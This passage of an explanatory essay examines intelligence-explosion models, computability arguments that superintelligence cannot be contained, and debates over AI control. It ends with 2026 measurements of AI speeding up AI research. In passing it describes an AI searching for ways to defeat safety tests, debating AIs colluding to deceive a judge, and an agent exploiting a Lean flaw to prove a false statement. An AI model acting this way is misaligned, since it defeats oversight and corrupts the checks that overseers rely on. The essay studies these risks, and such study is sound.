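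He also raises bottlenecks as an objection. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow tenth might be tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this possibility, but with a share of human-only tasks that shrinks as the technology improves. If that share fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit would rise from ten times to a hundred.

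Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion either, because automation also increases the amount of research. If the next improvement takes twice as much work but there are four times as many AI researchers, it will arrive sooner than the last one did. Tom Davidson and a co-author also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis in *Rebooting the singularity*, which they consider much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He argues against growth over many orders of magnitude, but a machine could far exceed the best people at nearly all tasks without being as far above them as they are above mice.

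### When self-improvement speeds up

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) use one number, r, to express whether the extra researchers outpace the growing difficulty of the research. They assume that AI does all the work of improving AI software and that the supply of chips is fixed. Software "doubles" when the same chips can do twice as much useful research, and r is the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

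One doubling of software therefore takes 1/r doublings of total research, and each software doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But there are now twice as many AI researchers, or equally good ones that are twice as productive, so:

Time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

Each doubling takes as long as the last if r is one, longer if r is below one, and less time if r is above one. The table gives Eth and Davidson's two examples, in which the first doubling takes a month.

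| Doubling | Time if r = 0.7 | Time if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |

If r is 0.7, progress slows, but software still improves 32-fold in about 300 days. By Eth and Davidson's very rough estimate, AI in 2025 was improving at a similar yearly rate, though part of that improvement came from more and better chips. If r is 3, the same 32-fold improvement takes about 74 days, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 82 days. That is physically impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. Nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

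To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the human research effort behind it had been growing. They estimated that efficiency doubled about every six months, with substantial uncertainty, and concluded that r was probably above one. But the computing power available for research was also growing, and if it caused some of the progress, an estimate that credits researchers with all of it is too high. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed doesn't show whether r is above one, because AI's help can speed up research either way.

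The calculation also assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, Davidson's co-author defended this assumption by noting that a company that keeps hiring eventually has to take weaker people, whereas copies of one talented engineer are all as good as the original. A critic answered that the copies would all share the engineer's blind spots. Both points seem right, and how much they matter probably depends on how varied the AI researchers' approaches are.

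Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that the runaway case also requires the cycle of improvement to keep getting shorter. If every new model takes three months to train, there can be only four generations a year, so capability can't rise towards infinity at a fixed date, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training as well, but Ord argues that the fastest growth would probably end once developers could not shorten the cycle any further.

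### Whether computing power blocks the loop

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and software improvements don't add chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more thinking can make up for a lack of computing power. Their model is:

Rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power for research, and L is the amount of research labour, human and AI. F combines K and L into an effective amount of research, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most one, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows with A.

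The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Suppose the two have equal weight in F and computing power stays fixed. If σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises the effective amount of research about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, the effective amount of research less than doubles, however much labour is added.

When σ is above one, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed one, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. When σ is below one, φ alone has to exceed one. If it did, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which they find implausible.

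One study estimated σ, a measure of how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research. It used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and measured how far the companies shifted from staff to computing as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. This gave a σ of 2.58, so labour could readily replace computing power. A second estimate assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models, which kept getting bigger and more expensive. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

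The data are too poor to decide between these answers. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their result does show that the two sides need to find out how well small experiments predict what will happen in large models. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from smaller experiments, because a fixed advantage from using them would not be enough.

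A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow recursive self-improvement, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers shortages for running the AI researchers and for training new models. The dispute over whether computing power limits self-improvement matters for restraint because nearly all of Miotti's chokepoints are in the supply of chips. Governments could slow self-improvement by controlling chips if it needs ever more computing power, but otherwise a company could make dangerous progress on the chips it already owns.

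### LeCun's case against current methods

These models of self-improvement start from an AI that can do AI research. LeCun doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an alternative, a machine with a world model that predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the machine can compare them and plan. The machine would learn largely from video and other sensory data, and it would predict an abstract description of what comes next instead of every detail. For example, if it watched a car approach a junction, it would try to predict which way the car will turn and ignore the movement of leaves on the trees. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on this approach.

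In a 2023 talk he also gave a mathematical argument against language models, which write an answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an n-piece answer is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, a 1,000-piece answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-piece answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

The calculation is right, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and that nothing can correct them. Models can now check and revise their work, and other software can catch their errors. The long computer-checked proofs that AI produced in 2026 would have been nearly impossible if mistakes could not be corrected.

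LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better. He has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Much of that visual information is repetitive, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the child learns from it. But a model's success in mathematics and programming is little evidence that it understands physical objects. It is better evidence that the model could do AI research, which is mostly mathematics, programming and experiments on computers. So even if LeCun is right about what language models lack, they might help researchers find the method he thinks is missing.

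### Why none of this gives a date

An argument from physical limits can show how much improvement is possible but not how fast engineers will achieve it. Chalmers takes "before long" in his first premise to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, choosing both periods to be cautious. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100 but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. This estimate was his judgement of the state of AI research at the time and doesn't follow from his premises. In 1996 Yudkowsky used a similar argument and hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, but he later abandoned that estimate.

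Eth and Davidson's model starts on the day AI takes over all software research. It can't predict when that day will come, only help estimate how long the next stage would last. If the first doubling took a month, a thousandfold improvement would take about four and a half years with r at 0.7 and 81 days with r at 3. Nobody knows how large an improvement ASI would require. If it were about a thousandfold, a government that waited for full automation before acting would have several years to respond in the first case and less than three months in the second.

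## Theorems and arguments about whether superintelligence could be controlled

Several years' warning would be of little use if no amount of preparation could make an ASI controllable. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and four colleagues (2016) offered a proof that strict containment is impossible because of limits on what any computer can calculate. The argument attracted wide press coverage after the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published it in January 2021.

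### From the halting problem to harm

The proof rests on the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no procedure can tell which is which for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it stops and stopping if the prediction is that it runs forever. The procedure would be wrong about that program, so it can't be right about all of them.

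Alfonseca and colleagues carry this result over to harm in five steps:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to the harmful act. If T runs forever, it never gets there. So the new program harms people exactly when T stops.
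4. Anyone who wants to know whether T stops can therefore ask Harm about the new program.
5. No procedure can answer that for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers above two one by one and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody had proved the conjecture when he wrote in November, and running the program for a million steps without incident would not show that it is safe.

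Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the halting result to almost any question about behaviour. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, and only some programs have it, no procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property. For example, a procedure can check whether any program is longer than a thousand lines, but not whether it will ever print the letter X. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people might not even know when superintelligence has arrived. They are right that no test would work on every machine, but people could still recognise many superintelligent machines by their achievements.

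### What the theorem leaves open

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies equally to phone apps. As Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people have good reason to feel safe using their phones every day. They doubt that the same "practical safety" would hold for superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't settle the matter. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), likewise argued that the theorem doesn't rule out practical safety work.

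The theorem also concerns a procedure that must sort every possible program. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that a particular program can still have a proof of safety, just as mathematicians can prove particular theorems without a method that settles every conjecture. One example is the busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues themselves use as a comparison. The problem is to find the largest number of symbols that a program of a given size can write before it stops, and no method solves it for every size. In 2016 the case of programs with five states was still open because researchers had been unable to analyse about 40 of them. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. But this took decades for programs far simpler than any AI, so analysing a finished superintelligence is unlikely to be easy.

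Their definition of containment is also demanding, because it requires a checker to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the proof, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that the checker would be unusable because people waiting for an answer would not know whether it was still analysing the threat. But an operator could keep each program switched off until the checker approved it. This would prevent any harmful program from running, though some harmless ones would wait forever.

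Control also involves more than predicting harm. An operator can unplug a computer without knowing whether its program would have stopped by itself. The theorem has no bearing on whether an ASI would let anyone unplug it.

### What the replies give up

One reply is to run only systems designed to be checkable. Alfonseca and colleagues reject this, arguing that an ASI that could help with epidemics or climate change would have to be able to run any program and take in the state of the world. But a system that can run any program may still have some proven limits. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification whatever programs people run on it. Kang and Kim explain that such proofs usually rely on an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts and that no step can break. If the invariant rules out the forbidden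 event, that event cannot happen in any run.

Requiring proof of safety means rejecting safe programs that nobody can prove safe. Pérez-Acle measured this loss in miniature systems, using a crude rule that rejected any system with a forbidden action anywhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. Better rules would reject fewer safe programs, but any trustworthy set of rules rejects some.

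Proof also moves the risk elsewhere. Kang and Kim name four places where a proof of safety can fail people:

- The program that checks the proof may have a bug.
- The mathematical theory behind the proof may be inconsistent.
- The formal definition of safety may omit something people care about.
- The deployed system may differ from the one in the proof.

The first of these has already happened, when an OpenAI agent used a flaw in Lean, the proof checker, to derive a false statement. Lean's developers fixed the flaw before OpenAI released its collection of proofs in October. For an ASI, the hardest part is probably defining safety, since nobody knows how to write "harms people" as a precise condition on a computer's behaviour.

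*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from components with proven properties and ensuring that it always stops. If the inputs also have a fixed size, someone could in principle determine whether the AI is aligned by testing all of them. This is impractical because even a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of text, has around 10³⁰¹ possible values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a judge, a program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. They accept that writing the judge is the main difficulty. They also warn that a model that stops after every answer can still run forever if an agent program keeps calling it, so the time limit has to apply to the whole agent.

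The paper also suggests giving the system a goal that includes a growing penalty for running time, so that it eventually prefers to stop. That works only if the system pursues the goal it was given, which is what the designers wanted to verify. A counter that cuts the system off avoids this problem, but it can't undo harm already done, and it rules out the long-running autonomous work that makes ASI attractive.

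Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a certificate for one fixed machine may no longer hold once the machine rewrites itself. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every certified system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. This result has the same limitation as the original theorem, because designers could build a system that only makes changes it can prove safe. They would give up every improvement that nobody can prove safe, which today would include any retraining of a large neural network.

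The remaining reply is to accept high probability in place of certainty. This has to mean a checker that is right about most of the programs it is likely to be given, because Pérez-Acle shows that even a checker that makes random choices can't be right at least two thirds of the time on every program. Checking only likely programs can work well. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. But Pérez-Acle also generated programs designed to defeat each of seven quick checkers, and every checker failed every time. Probabilistic assurance therefore gives up protection against an opponent who knows the test, and a superintelligence trying to pass could be such an opponent.

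### Yampolskiy and the burden of proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, combines the theorems with arguments from several other fields in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe.

One of his arguments concerns what control would mean. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally will stop in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible one will pull over where it is safe, and a more perceptive one might guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to a rest stop. At the extreme, the car takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for orders, because exercise would be good for them. As the machine relies more on its own judgement, people's mistakes become less dangerous but people also have less control. This trade-off is real, but people expect a good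 taxi driver to behave like the cars in the middle of this range, and most passengers would say they control where the taxi goes.

Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable, and says that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it. In effect, this puts the burden of proof on those who say control is possible, but it gives little reason to think control is impossible. The practice he describes suits problems with exact definitions, whereas he defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". Nobody can prove whether a problem stated so loosely is solvable. He quotes an early reply by Yudkowsky, who observed that calling safe superintelligence impossible is a claim about every possible design, which one working example would refute.

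If losing control would be irreversible, people who want to build ASI should have good evidence that they can control it, whatever the law requires. How much evidence is enough depends on what would be lost by waiting, and nobody can prove that even a bridge is perfectly safe. Optimists sometimes reverse the burden by asking sceptics to prove that the danger exists, as a commenter complained in the discussion of *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*. Either side can point to the other's lack of proof, so that lack doesn't show which side is right.

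A 1% risk of extinction is much better than a 20% risk, so Yampolskiy's claim that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake is wrong if taken literally. But risks accumulate. A 0.1% chance each year of losing control permanently comes to almost 10% over a century, and a 1% chance each year comes to 63%. Imperfect control could be good enough in the long run only if the yearly risk kept falling. If it started at 1% and halved every year, for example, the total would never exceed 2%.

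He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution there would cover the easier cases. But even if people could not control such a system, they might still be able to control a less capable one, or one that could not change itself.

### A faster and cleverer opponent

People might be unable to control a superintelligence in practice even if no theorem ruled out control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argues this in *Control Inversion* (2025). He says meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not meet these requirements with a superintelligence because they would be in conflict with something more capable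 than themselves, they could not keep up with it even if its goals were good, and competition would push companies to weaken their safeguards.

To illustrate the difference in speed, Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. One eight-hour working day for the executive lasts ten 40-hour weeks for the staff. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retells the analogy in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025) and finds it "quite persuasive". In his retelling, the staff mean well but work around an executive they can hardly ever reach, and gradually take over the decisions.

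The argument from speed is persuasive if nobody makes the company wait. But an executive could require the staff to stop before every major decision, and the company would then lose most of its advantage in speed. Stock exchanges do something similar when they halt trading after a sharp fall. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) itself proposes legal limits on the computing power used to run AI, partly to stop it from operating too quickly. Whether companies would accept such delays depends on their rivals, so the argument from speed relies heavily on the argument from competition.

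The five requirements also differ in difficulty. A passenger can pull a train's emergency brake without understanding the engine, but the train doesn't try to disable its brake. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a crashed plane or a melted reactor does damage but doesn't try to avoid the clean-up, whereas a capable AI whose goals conflict with ours would work against the people trying to stop it. For the same reason, Pérez-Acle's random programs are weak evidence about an ASI. Few random programs would defeat a safety test, but an AI that wanted to defeat the test would look for the ones that do.

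All this assumes that the AI's goals would conflict with people's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, gives reasons to expect that they would. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) starts from the claim that AI progress won't stop at human level, and adds three more:

- A superintelligence would very probably behave as if it had goals, because carrying out long and difficult projects means steering towards an outcome and getting round obstacles.
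- Those goals would very probably be wrong. Training selects for good behaviour in training, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour there.
- Wrong goals would be lethal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might interfere.

MIRI concludes that if researchers build ASI with anything like current understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It thinks governments can still prevent this by intervening.

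The step from wrong goals to extinction is the most disputed. People raise children whose values differ somewhat from their own, usually without disaster. MIRI answers that a small difference in values matters little in a being of roughly equal power but a great deal in one that can remake the world to suit itself. This is plausible if one system quickly gains overwhelming power, but less so if many systems improve slowly and people can correct the errors they find.

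### The case that people could control it

In 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in an online essay that AI is easy to control. In their view, parents pass on many of their values even though they can only influence a child from outside. Developers have more control, because they can read and change every number inside a neural network, and training adjusts all of these numbers towards the behaviour they want. Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

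Critics reply that being able to read the numbers doesn't mean understanding them, and that training may shape behaviour without shaping the goal behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants yet produced people who use contraception. Pope answers that evolution shaped genes and left each brain to learn its values afterwards, whereas training acts directly on the network that does the learning. He is right that the comparison is loose. But better tools don't guarantee that a goal learned under supervision will persist in a system powerful enough to ignore its supervisors, and argument alone can't establish how often such goals would persist.

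LeCun expects control to depend more on a machine's design than on its training. His proposed machine scores possible outcomes with a module that learning can't alter. This would stop its goals from drifting, but someone still has to write a score that captures what people want. Melo and colleagues found the same difficulty with their judge.

If people can't evaluate a superintelligence's work by themselves, other AI systems might help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge, on the theory that lying is harder than exposing a lie. In an idealised model, a judge limited to quick calculations can confirm claims that have short proofs. The same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can settle much harder questions, such as which player can force a win in a board game of limited length.

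Gumbau Mezquita objects that any AI able to supervise a general AI would itself be a general AI and need a supervisor, and so on without end. But a checker can be much simpler than the system it checks if that system has to supply the evidence. Lean is not a general intelligence and could never have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it confirmed the one that Alpöge produced with Claude in November. The harder objection is that few important claims come with such proofs. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater knows it contains a mistake but can't find it. Two AIs debating each other might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

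A related hope is that each generation of AI could check the next, so that nobody has to supervise something vastly more capable than themselves. OpenAI adopted such a plan in 2023 under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wanted to build an AI about as good as human safety researchers and use it to work out how to control its successors. Both left the company in 2024.

Errors can pass down such a chain. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on good goals, the chance that all goes well for 20 generations is 82%, and at 95% it falls to 36%. Like LeCun's calculation about language models, this assumes that nothing corrects a mistake later, but a generation with bad goals might not correct its successor. John Wentworth points out in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that methods for containing early AI aren't meant to work on superintelligence. He expects the greater danger to come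 from early AIs that aren't scheming, which might produce a plan for controlling superintelligence that looks right to everyone but fails.

The economist Joshua Gans suggests that an AI might refrain from developing more powerful AI without people having to stop it. In the model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips faces the same control problem as people do. It won't switch on a more powerful AI, because that AI would take its resources. But it has reason to hold back only until it solves the control problem, and its solution would protect its own goals, which may not be the ones people wanted.

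It may also be possible to avoid building a single superintelligent agent. Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that advanced AI could take the form of many services, each with a limited task. Aguirre favours a similar idea, "Tool AI", which would never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence in one system. Either approach would make many of the control problems easier to manage, but the people running such tools would have a constant incentive to join them into an agent that needs less supervision.

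### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

The claim that ASI is not provably controllable is true in the sense that no procedure can certify every safe program. But this doesn't show whether a particular ASI could be proven safe. Some versions of the claim also rely on a stricter standard of control than anyone needs. Haider, a philosopher who argues that containment is impossible, defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. By that standard, nobody controls the chess program Stockfish, because its users can't predict its moves, even though any of them can close it.

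The claim that ASI is not controllable in practice is a forecast that people would fail to control it even if they tried hard. Aguirre comes close to this view, but he allows that people might succeed with formally verified systems whose abilities they expanded gradually. This would require developers to reverse their current priorities almost completely, so his forecast depends on institutions as much as on machines. A control method that kept working as systems became more capable would be evidence against his forecast, though success with weaker systems could not completely refute it.

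MIRI's claim that ASI is not controllable by today's methods is easier to defend, because nobody can show that any current method would work on a superintelligence. It doesn't follow that building ASI would end in extinction, since an untested method might work. MIRI's claim supports delaying ASI until better methods exist, but an indefinite ban needs the stronger claim that people would fail in practice whatever methods they developed. The halting theorem supports neither policy by itself, because it applies equally to software that people already have good reason to trust.

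## Experiments and incidents with present systems

Machines already do part of AI research, and in 2026 several groups tried to measure how much difference they make. The most thorough attempt was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

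### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR based its published estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for this drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

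Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR credited most of the current acceleration to AI. But according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

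One of those factors may have been a change in training. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed this to AI assistance, because coding agents were still too weak. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from the same method a year later. If so, the doubling gives little reason to expect another.

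Anyone can check this comparison against public benchmark scores, which also show the jump. The comparison might also help explain METR's figure of 1.4, because OpenAI's earlier jump had already raised the industry's pace. Direct evidence of what AI has contributed in recent months would be the best answer to the comparison. METR had such evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report that, as METR understood it, AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Even if AI is responsible for the acceleration so far, reaching ASI would require the gains to extend to work that nobody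 can grade automatically, and each speed-up to help produce the next.

### Why Anthropic's figures range from 2 to 45

Other figures from Anthropic are much larger than two. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was shipping eight times as much code per quarter as the 2021–2025 average. By the third quarter, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), which cites a securities filing. Staff have said informally that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

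All of these can be true while overall progress only doubles, because they measure different stages of the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the speed-up in researchers' own labour:

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
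2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra's guess for the current speed-up in labour is about tenfold.

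This is close to the 12-fold figure from staff, but the match only weakly supports either number. Giving labour and experiments equal weight is an assumption, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR (2025) trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial is better evidence about self-reports than about current productivity. In May 2026, METR (2026) also judged that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

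The amount of code also exaggerates the gain because people with a fast coding agent take on jobs that were not worth doing before. METR (2026) separates speed (how much less time tasks take) from value (how much more useful work gets done). An engineer who has an agent build ten small tools in an afternoon produces far more code than usual, but most of the tools may be of little use.

### The 26% figure

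In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while a person only supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

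IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its staff's work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

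An AI that rates its own contribution may be too generous. Epoch AI found in November that models preferred their own output to better work by people, though judging quality is different from judging who did the work. Even if the ratings are right, the 26% figure measures Claude's share of the work, not its share of the progress. If Claude had finished its share instantly and everything else had gone at the old speed, the whole process would have been only 1.35 times as fast. Because Claude also helps with most of the rest, the actual speed-up could be larger.

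The change since February is more informative than the level, provided the ratings are equally generous throughout. A smaller test from Anthropic also suggests improvement. Researchers gave Claude difficult moments from real research sessions and asked it to choose the next step. It matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

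### A different answer from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

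In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His account differs from the company's October report, but the two may be compatible. If research is getting harder, AI could contribute a great deal to each new model and still only keep progress at its old rate. The report deserves more weight on whether progress has accelerated, because it was based on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was giving an opinion.

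Google DeepMind may differ from Anthropic because it relies less on autonomous agents. If nostalgebraist is right, the two companies may also have adopted the same training methods at different times, and the later adopter would show a jump in the past year. Each company uses its own index, which may account for some of the difference.

### Tests of research skill

Outside groups have tested research skill directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight AI research problems and measured how well they chose experiments and interpreted the results. The model described each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carried it out on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported back. Each run ended after 40 hours of computing. The researchers also recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, to work under the same conditions, and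 used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

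When progress slows towards the end of a run, a large gain in efficiency may come with only a small gain in what the research achieves. For example, if an expert spends the last twenty hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in half the time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and it found no new components. The experts didn't invent anything new either, so the problems may leave little room for invention. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

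Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's growth model, which moved the model's median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill on small, clearly scored problems carries over to research on enormous clusters of chips, and that the trend can continue even if it comes to depend on new ideas.

Epoch AI ran a broader test for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), using tasks from its own work. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Jaffe and Sherburn had given models a fixed problem and, in most runs,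 a score to improve, whereas the models in Epoch's test had to judge for themselves what counted as a good result. In both tests, models did better when the goal was already precise.

Epoch's results also bear on METR's estimate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have about the same score on Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Fable 82%. This fits METR's suggestion that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Models with equal scores on an index like AECI can therefore differ greatly in useful ability, so the index could start growing twice as fast without useful ability doing the same.

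### How much outsiders could check

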